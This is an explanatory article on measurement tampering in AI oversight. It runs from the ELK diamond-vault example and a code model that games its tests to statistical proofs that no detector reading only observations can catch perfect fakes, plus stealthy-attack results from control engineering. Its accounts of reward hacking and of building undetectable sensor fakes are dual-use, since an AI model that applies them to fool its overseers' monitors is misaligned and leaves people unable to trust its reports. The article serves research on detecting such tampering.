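# Why perfect sensor tampering defeats every detector that looks only at observations

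## The vault, the camera and the detector

Sensor tampering is interference that makes a measuring device give a reassuring reading when something is wrong. Burglars do it when they feed old footage into a security camera's cable, and householders do it when they slow down an electricity meter. AI developers face a similar problem because they often train systems on measurements of results they cannot check directly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program-writing model that developers reward for passing tests. The model may force the tests to pass without doing the task.

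The obvious defence is a tamper detector, a rule that examines the readings and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. But if faked readings have the same probability distribution as honest ones, no such rule can tell them apart, however clever the rule or large the dataset. The proof is short, but it is harder to work out whether this limit applies to a particular detector and what to do if it does.

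### How the vault works

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known illustration. An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other parts that a computer can operate). The owner can watch the diamond's room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so the owner builds an AI system to operate them.

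The system's central component is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's stream so far as the starting situation, along with a plan, which is a sequence of actions for the actuators. It forecasts the images the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. Those images are observations, meaning what the sensors report, as distinct from the state of the world.

A human overseer then judges whether the forecast images look good. Nobody has time to do this for every possible plan, so another model learns to imitate the overseer's judgements, and a search procedure picks a candidate plan whose images score well. The overseer can read some of the plans and see what they would do. Many are far too complicated for that, but limiting the vault to plans its owner could follow would make it little better than the owner at protecting the diamond.

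The search ranks plans only by the camera images they produce. Suppose one plan bolts the doors as the thief arrives and keeps the diamond on its pedestal nine times out of ten. Another plan lets the thief take the diamond but slides a convincing picture of the room in front of the lens, and this works 99 times out of 100. If the score is the probability that the camera ends up showing a diamond, the first plan gets 0.90 and the second gets 0.99, so the search picks the second.

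Nothing malfunctioned, and only the thief meant any harm. The predictor correctly forecast the images for both plans, and the search maximised exactly the score the owner chose. A wider search would not fix this, because it would find better fakes as well as better defences.

The owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it, because it may fail once plans become sophisticated enough. They also don't want the owner to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They count even a guard who walks in and writes a report as a sensor, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. Extra sensors help by making a fake harder to build, but a plan that fakes all of them still gets the top score.

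### What the image can and cannot separate

After the vault carries out a plan, the diamond is either there or gone, and the camera either shows it or does not. Three of the four combinations matter.

| Case | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest case | On the pedestal | A diamond |
| Visible theft | Gone | An empty pedestal |
| Tampered case | Gone | A diamond |

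An overseer can rule out visible thefts by rejecting any plan that ends with an empty pedestal on screen, but cannot use the image to tell the honest case from the tampered one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions to the problem, describes two such worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. The observations are identical, so anyone who judges from the images alone whether the diamond is still there must give the same answer in both.

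Some attempts at tampering don't get that far. The same write-up describes a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera records this. If the thief halves that time with each new attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second on the tenth, and may well do so entirely between two frames of video. In that case the camera records no evidence of the tampering, even though the robbery is almost the same as on the ninth attempt.

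Tampering is perfect when the observations it produces have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, given everything else the overseer can see. Honest images of the vault vary with the light, the dust and the electrical noise in the camera, and a perfect fake has to reproduce all this variation in the right proportions. A single still photograph would fail, because the noise in real footage changes from frame to frame. If the overseer also has a pressure plate under the diamond, the images have to fit the plate's readings.

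### Scoring a detector

A detector is any rule that takes some data and returns either an alarm or no alarm. The data might be camera images, the plan, or numbers from inside the predictor. A detector can go wrong by missing a tampered case, so the owner loses the diamond, or by flagging an untampered one, so the owner rejects a good plan.

Suppose an engineer tries a detector on 1,000 honest cases and 100 tampered ones, having staged the tampering and so knowing which is which.

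| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of tampered cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of honest cases it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The two rates have to be reported together, because a detector that flags every case has a detection rate of 100%.

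Neither rate depends on how common tampering is, but the share of alarms that are right depends on it heavily. In the table, 80 of the 130 alarms are right, or 62%. If the engineer had staged only 10 tampered cases and the detector had caught 8 of them, 8 of 58 alarms would be right, or 14%, with both rates unchanged. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the general rule. With *r* honest cases for every tampered one, a false alarm rate *F* and a detection rate *D*, the share of correct alarms is 1 / (1 + *r* × *F* / *D*). In a simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), that share fell from 0.87 to 0.39 when the cases of interest went from one in ten to one in a hundred. A tamper detector that does well on an evenly split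 test set may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a vault where tampering is rare.

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and raise the alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but also flags more honest cases. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the probability that a random tampered case gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, with ties counting as half.

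The AUROC of a very small test can be worked out by hand. Suppose three honest cases score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two tampered cases score 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each tampered case with each honest one gives six pairs. The tampered case scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every tampered case above every honest one gets 1.

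The AUROC can mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no owner would use. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose full AUROCs were indistinguishable, although one was clearly better at false alarm rates below 10%. An owner reluctant to throw away good plans would want to operate in that range.

The choice of test cases can be more misleading. Suppose the engineer counts visible thefts as tampering, and they make up half of the tampered cases. A detector that only checks for an empty pedestal gets every comparison involving a visible theft right and ties on every comparison involving real tampering. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though it cannot recognise tampering at all. Roger and colleagues avoid this by using only cases in which all the measurements look good, and comparing those where the good result is real with those where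 it is not.

### Looking for what is rare

The owner of the vault probably has plenty of footage from ordinary days and few, if any, examples of clever tampering. Anomaly detection is a field of statistics that deals with this situation. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In practice, an analyst fits a model to normal data and flags any observation to which the model assigns a very low probability. Banks use this method to catch card fraud, and websites use it to flag logins from a strange device in a distant country.

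*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) states the method simply. The method takes the probability density *f* that the model assigns to an observation *y* and computes the surprisal, −log *f*(*y*), which is large when the observation is improbable. It then finds the probability *p* that a normal observation would have a surprisal at least that large, and flags the observation if *p* is no greater than a chosen level, say 1%. If the model is right and every case is normal, the method will flag 1% of cases.

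Suppose the brightness of the image patch around the diamond follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. A reading of 115 is three standard deviations from the mean, with a *p* of about 0.003, so it sets off the alarm. A reading of 104 has a *p* of about 0.42 and passes. The method also works when the data don't follow a bell curve. If the lamps are on by day (brightness near 100) and off at night (near 20), a reading of 60 is close to the overall average but almost never occurs. Surprisal flags this reading, which a rule based on distance from the average would miss.

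This kind of detector is appealing for the vault because the owner needs no examples of tampering and no theory of how a thief might do it, and can fix the false alarm rate in advance. A clumsy fake, with the wrong brightness or no camera noise, would stand out.

But the owner has fixed only the false alarm rate. The method doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate, because that depends on how improbable the tampered observations are under the model of normal ones, and the search has been choosing plans whose images look good. A fake image with a brightness of 104 passes for the same reason a genuine image does. Against perfect tampering, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, whatever level the owner picks, and the same is true of every other test on the observations.

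The owner could look for rare plans instead of rare images. This at least uses different data, but a rare plan may be an unusually good defence, and the owner built the system to find defences they had not thought of.

The only remaining source of evidence is the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the tampered camera would show. Training a model to report this knowledge is not a dependable way to uncover it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training by feedback on a system's behaviour alone is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Another approach is to inspect the predictor's computation without relying on its reports.

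Mechanistic anomaly detection, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, flags cases in which a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason. For example, the predictor might forecast that the camera will show a diamond because a picture of one will be in front of the lens. The overseers supply a trusted set of cases in which they are confident that no tampering occurred. The method then looks for outputs that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes as arising from mechanisms absent from that set.

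Whether a proposed detector reads images or the inside of a model, judging it means answering these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What is the best that any test could do with the data this detector receives?
2. Is the fake really perfect, or does it leave some trace in the observations?
3. If it leaves none, what information does the predictor have that the detector lacks?
4. Which internal signal would carry that information to the detector?
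5. Would the same signal also set off the alarm for an honest success of an unfamiliar kind?
6. What has to be true of the predictor for the signal to mean what the designer takes it to mean?
7. How well does the detector score on cases in which every reading looks good?

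## Calculating the best that any test on observations can do

Trying detectors one at a time tells an engineer little about the untried ones. Hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for choosing between two explanations of the same data, puts an upper limit on how well any detector can perform, including detectors that nobody has invented yet.

Let *P* be the distribution of observations in honest cases and *Q* the distribution in tampered cases. *P*(*o*) is then the probability that an honest case produces the observation *o*. A camera image is a finite grid of bounded whole numbers, so there are finitely many possible images and we can use sums; continuous readings require integrals instead. Let φ(*o*) be the probability that a detector raises an alarm when it receives *o*. For most detectors this is always 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the detector decides partly at random.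 The error rates depend on the detector only through φ, so the same analysis applies to a brightness check and to a neural network with billions of parameters.

### The proof, line by line

1. The false alarm rate is *F* = Σ *P*(*o*) φ(*o*), and the detection rate is *D* = Σ *Q*(*o*) φ(*o*), where each sum runs over all possible observations.
2. Subtracting gives *D* − *F* = Σ [*Q*(*o*) − *P*(*o*)] φ(*o*).
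3. Let *A* be the set of observations that are more probable under tampering, those with *Q*(*o*) > *P*(*o*). Inside *A* the bracket is positive and φ(*o*) is at most 1, so each term is at most *Q*(*o*) − *P*(*o*). Outside *A* the bracket is zero or negative and φ(*o*) is at least 0, so no term is above zero.
4. Therefore *D* − *F* ≤ *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*).
5. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. No event has a wider gap than *A*, because adding an observation from outside *A* contributes nothing or less than nothing, and removing one from *A* loses something positive. (The largest gap in the other direction is the same size, because both distributions add up to 1.)

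So the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. A detector that raises the alarm exactly when the observation is in *A* reaches this limit.

When *P* = *Q*, every bracket in step 2 is zero, so the two rates are equal for every φ. No detector then does better than one that ignores the images and flags cases at random.

Suppose, to have some numbers, that the camera produces only three kinds of image.

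| Image | Honest (*P*) | Tampered (*Q*) | *Q* − *P* | *Q* / *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.50 |
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.86 |
| Bright | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 3.00 |

Only bright images are in *A*, and the total variation distance is 0.2, so no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 20 percentage points. A detector that flags only bright images reaches this limit, catching 30% of tampered cases and flagging 10% of honest ones. Flagging normal images too raises the detection rate to 90% but the false alarm rate to 80%, which narrows the gap to 10 points.

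In their graduate textbook *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) state the result in terms of errors. The smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 0.8 in the example. If the distance is zero, the smallest sum is 1, which a detector that never raises the alarm already achieves.

The bound also limits the AUROC. If the distance is *V*, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most *V* and cannot exceed 1, so the area under the ROC curve is at most ½ + *V* − *V*²/2. With *V* = 0.2, this limit is 0.68, and the best detector for the three-image camera gets 0.625. With *V* = 0, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

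The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum total variation distance from a detector's score. Suppose a designer reports an AUROC of 0.9 for a detector that sees only images. Unless the score was luck, the distance in those tests was at least 0.55. The fakes were therefore far from perfect, and the score is no evidence of how the detector would do against perfect ones.

### The best test thresholds a ratio

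Flagging *A* gives the widest gap, but an owner who wants to avoid discarding good plans may prefer, for example, the highest detection rate possible with 1% false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933 which test achieves this. Their test computes the likelihood ratio *Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*), which is how many times more probable the observation is under tampering, and raises the alarm if the ratio is above some threshold *t*. If the ratio equals *t*, the test raises the alarm with a fixed probability, chosen so that the false alarm rate exactly equals the owner's limit.

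Flagging an image *o* adds *P*(*o*) to the false alarm rate and *Q*(*o*) to the detection rate, so the best test starts with the images that have the highest ratio *Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*). With the three-image camera, an owner who accepts a false alarm rate of 45% should flag all the bright images and half of the normal ones. This gives a false alarm rate of 0.10 + 0.35, or 45%, and a detection rate of 0.30 + 0.30, or 60%.

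The proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma is nearly as short as the previous one. Let φ\* be the likelihood-ratio test with threshold *t* and rates *F*\* and *D*\*, and let φ be any other test whose false alarm rate *F* is no higher than *F*\*. For each observation, consider the product

[φ\*(*o*) − φ(*o*)] × [*Q*(*o*) − *t* *P*(*o*)].

If *Q*(*o*) is above *t* *P*(*o*), then φ\*(*o*) is 1 and neither factor is negative. If it is below, φ\*(*o*) is 0 and neither factor is positive. If the two are equal, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and summing it over all observations gives *D*\* − *D* ≥ *t* (*F*\* − *F*) ≥ 0, so the other test detects no more than the likelihood-ratio test.

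Against perfect tampering, the ratio is 1 for every image. A threshold below 1 flags every image, and a threshold above 1 flags none. At a threshold of exactly 1, every image ties, so the best test flags each one with the same fixed probability. An owner who allows 1% false alarms gets a detection rate of 1%. Polyanskiy and Wu plot all the pairs of rates that some test can achieve, and when *P* = *Q* this region shrinks to the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

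Computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing *Q*, the exact distribution of the thief's fakes. No real owner knows *Q*, and detectors that look for improbable images use only a model of *P*. But the lemma shows that even an owner who knew *Q* would do no better than these detectors.

### Scores, embeddings and trained detectors

Few detectors work directly on pixels. One might reduce each image to a suspicion score. Another might use a trained vision model to turn the image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises what the image contains. A researcher might reasonably hope that a good enough embedding would reveal a difference hidden in the raw pixels.

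Processing the images first cannot help a detector distinguish the two cases if the pixels have identical distributions. Call the processing step *g*, and let ψ be a detector that works on its output. Then ψ(*g*(*o*)) is a probability of raising the alarm for each image *o*, so it is one of the functions φ that the proof already covers. More generally, processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish, a result known as the data-processing inequality (Luccioli, 2025, *Information theory in Lean*).

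Processing can't increase total variation distance, because every event about the output is also an event about the input. For example, "the score is above 7" picks out the same cases as "the image is one of those that score above 7". The largest difference in probability between the two distributions over output events therefore can't exceed the largest difference over input events. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the inequality for a family of distances between distributions, including when the processing is random.

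Processing can lose information. Suppose a filter on the three-image camera reports only whether an image is normal or unusual (dark or bright). Honest images are unusual with probability 0.3 and tampered ones with probability 0.4, so the total variation distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Embeddings are still useful in practice, because a small detector may find a pattern in an embedding that it would miss in a million pixels. That brings the detector closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it. If the ceiling is zero, embeddings can't help, and neither can a caption that a vision-language model writes about the image or the verdict it reaches after an hour of reasoning.

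This result holds only if *g* receives just the observation and, optionally, random numbers independent of the tampering. If *g* also receives the plan, the inequality applies to the image and plan together, and their joint distributions with and without tampering may well differ. The predictor's activations depend on the plan, so they could still be evidence of tampering even when the image distributions are equal.

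Now suppose that engineers have unlimited training images, each correctly labelled honest or tampered. Training amounts to choosing one φ from a huge set, and since the two rates are equal for every φ, they are equal for the chosen one. The network may score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, but new cases come without labels, and on those it will flag honest and tampered images equally often.

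Bayes' rule shows what an ideal learner would end up with. If a share π of all cases is tampered, the probability that a case with image *o* is tampered is

π *Q*(*o*) / [π *Q*(*o*) + (1 − π) *P*(*o*)].

When *P* = *Q*, this equals π for every image, so more data brings the network's output closer to π, the overall rate of tampering.

*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, a plan for putting such proofs into the proof-checking language Lean, gives the corresponding error. If the data don't depend on which hypothesis is true, the lowest achievable probability of a wrong answer is the smaller of the two hypotheses' prior probabilities. If 1% of cases are tampered with, this minimum is 1%. A detector that never raises the alarm achieves it, and is therefore 99% accurate without detecting any tampering.

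### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the vault's owner has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are tampered, and the tampering is perfect. A detector that uses only the images flags 5% of cases. Since it flags tampered and honest cases at the same rate, on average 5 of its 500 alarms are for tampered cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
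| Share tampered | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Before looking at the detector's output, the owner should put the probability of tampering in any given case at 1%. It stays at 1% whether or not the detector raises an alarm. An owner who rejects all 500 flagged plans loses 495 good plans to avoid 5 bad ones, and would do equally well by rejecting 500 plans at random.

By contrast, an alarm from the earlier detector, which has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would raise the probability of tampering from 1% to about 14%. An alarm multiplies the prior odds of tampering, here 1 to 99, by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. That factor is 16 for the earlier detector, but it is always 1 against perfect tampering, whatever the threshold.

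These are averages, and a useless detector can score well on a particular test by chance. If each of the 100 tampered cases has a 5% chance of an alarm, the detector will flag nine or more of them in about 6% of tests, and may look nearly twice as good as guessing. An engineer who tries twenty useless detectors, with their alarms independent of one another, has about a 73% chance of finding at least one that does this well, but its advantage would disappear on a fresh set of cases.

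### Longer recordings

Giving the detector more images does not help if *P* and *Q* agree on every image, although taking more measurements usually helps when they are noisy. Suppose the detector receives *n* independent images, all from honest cases or all from tampered ones. The probability of a batch is the product of the probabilities of its images, so *P* and *Q* also agree on every batch. The likelihood ratio of every batch is therefore 1, and the total variation distance is still zero for any *n*.

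More data does help if the distributions differ at all. Polyanskiy and Wu show that for any fixed, distinct *P* and *Q*, the total variation distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The difference between a perfect fake and a nearly perfect one is therefore much larger over many images than over one.

The KL divergence is convenient for keeping track of this. It is the average, over tampered observations, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

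KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*o*) log [*Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*)].

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it adds up over independent observations. With natural logarithms, the three-image camera has a divergence of about 0.17 per image, or about 17 for a hundred images. Perfect tampering has a divergence of zero per image, so the total for a hundred images is also zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so a small divergence guarantees a small gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

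If the detector receives a whole recording, *P* and *Q* have to be distributions over whole recordings, because successive frames of a video are not independent. Suppose a thief plays a ten-second loop of genuine footage. Each frame by itself has exactly the distribution of an honest frame, but the noise repeats every ten seconds, which never happens in honest video. A detector that compares frames ten seconds apart will catch the loop. Perfect tampering therefore has to match the relations between frames as well as the frames themselves.

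### Strictly stealthy attacks

Control engineers reached the same limit while studying how to detect attacks on systems such as power stations and chemical plants. In these systems, a controller reads sensors and sends commands, and an attacker may interfere with the readings or the commands. In much of the early work, researchers studied whether an attack would get past one particular kind of alarm, so they didn't establish whether a better alarm would catch it.

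In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) let the controller use any detection algorithm. They define an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector has a detection rate above its false alarm rate at any time. The definition can't require a detection rate of zero, because a detector that flags every case also flags every attack.

Their attacker replaces the commands going to the plant. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, study false sensor readings, which are closer to the vault. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can get the sum of its miss rate and false alarm rate below 1. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, this means that no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate. They state a theorem that an attack is strictly stealthy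 if and only if the KL divergence between the attacked and attack-free measurements is zero at every time step. Bai and colleagues derive the same equivalence for their setting from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The proof at the start of this section covers both halves of the theorem. If the divergence is zero, the distributions are identical and no detector beats guessing. If it is positive, they differ somewhere, so the set *A* is more probable under attack than without it, and a detector that flags *A* beats guessing, though perhaps by very little. In the later paper *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2023) write the definition directly in terms of error rates, requiring that the detection rate never exceed the false alarm rate. They also note that the detector may combine all the measurements since the system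 started.

For a linear plant, Bai and colleagues split the divergence per time step into two parts. Their controller forecasts each measurement from the earlier ones, and in normal running the forecast errors are independent of one another and follow a known bell curve. The first part measures how far the distribution of each error departs from that curve, and the second measures how much the past errors help predict the next one. A strictly stealthy attack has to keep both at zero. The kind of repetition that makes looped footage detectable would make the second part positive.

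### Feasibility and other data

The theorem applies when the distributions are identical, but it gives no reason to think that an attacker can make them identical while doing damage. Bai and colleagues measure damage by how much worse the controller's estimates of the plant become, and in their setting a strictly stealthy attacker can't do any. Their attacker controls the commands but not the sensors, so if the readings look entirely normal, the controller's estimates are as accurate as before. An attacker who controls the sensors has more freedom, but Khazraei and Pajic warn that strict stealthiness may not be possible in general, and most of their analysis concerns attacks that allow detectors a small advantage.

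A detector's failure doesn't show that the tampering was perfect. The upper limit on detection assumes a detector that knows both distributions, and a real one knows much less. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) consider a monitor that knows the normal statistics but has only one recording of the possibly attacked output. If those statistics change over time, one recording isn't enough to check whether the distributions match. They therefore aim to detect only attacks whose effect on the statistics persists. This excludes any attack that ends after a finite time, even if it was far from perfect while it lasted.

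The theorem also applies only to the data that *P* and *Q* describe. Suppose the owner's computer switches a lamp in the vault on or off at random every second, and the thief plays a recording from another evening, when the lamp was also being switched this way. The recording has exactly the distribution of honest footage, so no test on the images alone can expose it. But the computer logs the switching, and honest footage always matches the log. The old recording has a 1 in 2 chance of matching it in any given second, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it for ten seconds in a row. Control engineers call this watermarking, and *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) lists it among the active methods for exposing replayed data.

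This is why the definition of perfect tampering includes the words "given everything else the overseer can see". Let *c* stand for all of that: the log, the time of day, whatever the owner can make out of the plan. The likelihood ratio for *c* and the image together is

[*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)] × [*Q*(*o* given *c*) / *P*(*o* given *c*)].

Perfect tampering makes the second factor 1, so the image adds nothing to what the owner could conclude from *c*. Perfect tampering does not limit the first factor. Suppose half of all tampered plans move a panel close to the camera, but only one honest plan in a hundred does. Seeing such a movement in the plan multiplies the odds of tampering by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to about 34% before the owner looks at any image.

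## Checking whether the fake is really perfect

The ceiling on detection falls to zero only if the fake matches honest observations in every respect that the overseer could check. Most real fakes fail this condition somewhere. Anyone evaluating a tamper detector should find out how much the fake differs from honest observations and whether the overseer can increase that difference.

### What a fake has to match

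| Fake | What it gets right | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| One plausible photograph | A single image | The next frame, which has exactly the same noise |
| A looped recording | Every frame, and the relations between frames within one loop | Comparing frames one loop apart |
| A separate long recording for each sensor | Everything about each sensor taken alone | Comparing the sensors at the same moment |
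| One long recording of all the sensors together | All relations over time and between sensors | A record of what should have happened today |
| A perfect fake | All of this, given everything the overseer can see | Nothing in the observations |

The mismatch between sensors can be large even when each recording is flawless. Suppose two cameras film a room with a flickering lamp, and their brightness readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A thief replaces each camera's feed with genuine footage from a different evening, so the correlation drops to zero. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.45 in untampered footage. An alarm that goes off when the readings differ by more than 0.88 has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 54% of these fakes from a single pair of readings.

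As with the randomly switched lamp, the match also has to hold given everything else the overseer knows. If a fake mixes day and night footage in the right proportions but ignores the time of day, an overseer with a clock can detect it. The overseer can therefore expose a previously perfect fake by learning something new that honest footage would have to fit.

Some attackers try only to get past one particular alarm. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, study an alarm that goes off when the gap between a reading and its forecast is too large. A "zero-alarm" attack keeps every gap below the threshold. But a working alarm sometimes goes off by chance. If it normally does so for 5% of readings, the probability of 100 readings in a row without an alarm is only 0.6%, so an operator might notice that the alarms have stopped. A "hidden"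 attack avoids this by setting off the alarm exactly as often as untampered readings do. However, it matches only the share of gaps above the threshold. The sizes of the gaps can still be quite wrong, so a different test on the same data could catch the attack.

### Small flaws add up

Consider a fake whose readings are shifted upwards by δ = 0.04 standard deviations. The readings are independent and follow a bell curve, with mean 0 in honest cases and δ in tampered ones, and the overseer knows δ. After *n* readings, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

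δ(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *n*δ²/2.

The likelihood ratio rises with the average reading, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test raises the alarm when the average is high enough. The average of *n* honest readings has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, and a threshold of 1.645/√*n* gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The detection rate is then Φ(δ√*n* − 1.645), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

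| Readings | Total KL divergence | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 35.2% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 99.1% |

With one reading, the test is barely better than guessing, but with 10,000 it almost never misses. The overseer can still detect a flaw half as large by taking four times as many readings. The thief has to keep the fake running for as long as the diamond is gone, which gives the overseer time to collect them.

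The 99.1% detection rate depends on the overseer knowing a lot. If the shift could be in either direction, the usual two-sided test catches 97.9%. If it affects one of 1,000 pixels and the overseer doesn't know which, checking each pixel separately, with thresholds strict enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, catches only about 48%. An overseer who has to estimate the honest average from 10,000 earlier readings catches 88%. Neighbouring video frames are rarely independent, so 10,000 frames may give only as much information as far fewer independent readings.

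Changes that occur without tampering are a harder problem. If an ageing lamp shifts genuine footage by the same 0.04 standard deviations, the test will flag cases without tampering 99.1% of the time. Long recordings therefore expose a small flaw only if the overseer knows what genuine footage looks like with an error smaller than the flaw. The vault's owner could also look for flaws before running a plan by drawing thousands of forecasts from the predictor, but the predictor's errors would have to be smaller than the flaw too.

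### Two meanings of nearly perfect

Control engineers call attacks ε-stealthy when they are nearly, but not strictly, stealthy. They define the term in two ways, which can give completely different results for the same fake.

Khazraei and Pajic call an attack ε-stealthy if every detector's miss rate and false alarm rate add up to at least 1 − ε, however long the overseer watches. With ε = 0.1, this means no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. They show that an attack meets this standard if the KL divergence over all readings so far never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.1. The shifted fake reaches that limit after 12 readings. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the gap between the detection and false alarm rates for this fake doesn't pass 10 points until the 40th reading.

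Bai and colleagues instead limit how fast a detector's false alarm rate can fall towards zero as readings accumulate. They consider detectors that keep the miss rate below some fixed level, and call an attack ε-stealthy if no such detector's false alarm rate shrinks exponentially at a rate faster than ε per reading. For attacks whose long-run averages settle down, this is equivalent to a KL divergence per reading of at most ε in the long run.

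The shifted fake has a divergence of 0.0008 per reading, so by this definition it is always ε-stealthy for ε = 0.0008. Yet after 10,000 readings, an overseer could catch half of such fakes with a false alarm rate of only about 3 in 100,000. Khazraei and Pajic make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the rate version lets the total divergence grow steadily, so the overseer may eventually detect the attack.

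The rate version can also miss brief, obvious flaws. If a thief's screen takes a second to go up and the fake is perfect from then on, the divergence per frame tends to zero as the recording gets longer, even though that one second may be enough to give the thief away. An engineer who reads that an attack is "ε-stealthy" should therefore check which quantity ε limits and over what period.

Khazraei and Pajic show that an attacker can sometimes meet the stricter standard while doing unlimited damage. Their result applies to systems that are unstable without a controller, such as some aircraft. The attacker first adds a tiny offset to the readings. The controller corrects for it, which makes the real aircraft drift, and the attacker subtracts the growing drift from the readings. The readings then look like those of a flight that began from a very slightly different position. A well-designed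 controller soon removes the effect of a different start, so the evidence shrinks quickly enough for its total to stay small.

Bai and colleagues calculate how much damage a given ε allows when the attacker changes commands and not readings. For one sensor and ε = 0.0008, the controller's mean squared forecasting error can rise by at most about 6% of the normal variance of its forecast errors. For small ε, the extra error is roughly proportional to the square root of ε, so an attacker who becomes four times harder to detect can still do about half the damage.

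### Adding sensors and knowing the plant

An overseer who doubts the readings can take more of them. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) work out how much this helps against an attacker who knows everything about the system. They treat the system as linear and, in their main analysis, free of noise, so the readings either prove that something is wrong or provide no evidence either way.

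A static monitor compares readings taken at the same moment and checks whether any state of the system could have produced them. Suppose the state is a list of numbers *x*, which the matrix *C* turns into readings *Cx*. An undetectable attack that alters exactly *k* sensors exists if and only if some *x* makes exactly *k* entries of *Cx* nonzero. So to fake a change in the state, the attacker has to alter every sensor that would have responded to a real one.

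Extra sensors protect only the quantities they measure. If three scales under the diamond's pedestal all measure its weight, a thief has to fake all three readings, but the scales don't make it harder to fake the reading of the vault's only thermometer. A static monitor also can't detect an attack on the system itself, because the altered state is still a possible state and sensors that haven't been tampered with give consistent readings of it.

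A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system changes over time. For example, if a tank loses a tenth of its water every hour and has a steady inflow, an attacker who controls only the level sensor must report levels that obey the same law to avoid detection. Any difference between the reported and true levels must therefore also shrink by a tenth every hour, so a 10-centimetre error becomes less than 1 centimetre within a day. In general, an attack escapes every dynamic monitor if and only if a normal run from some starting state would have given exactly the same readings.

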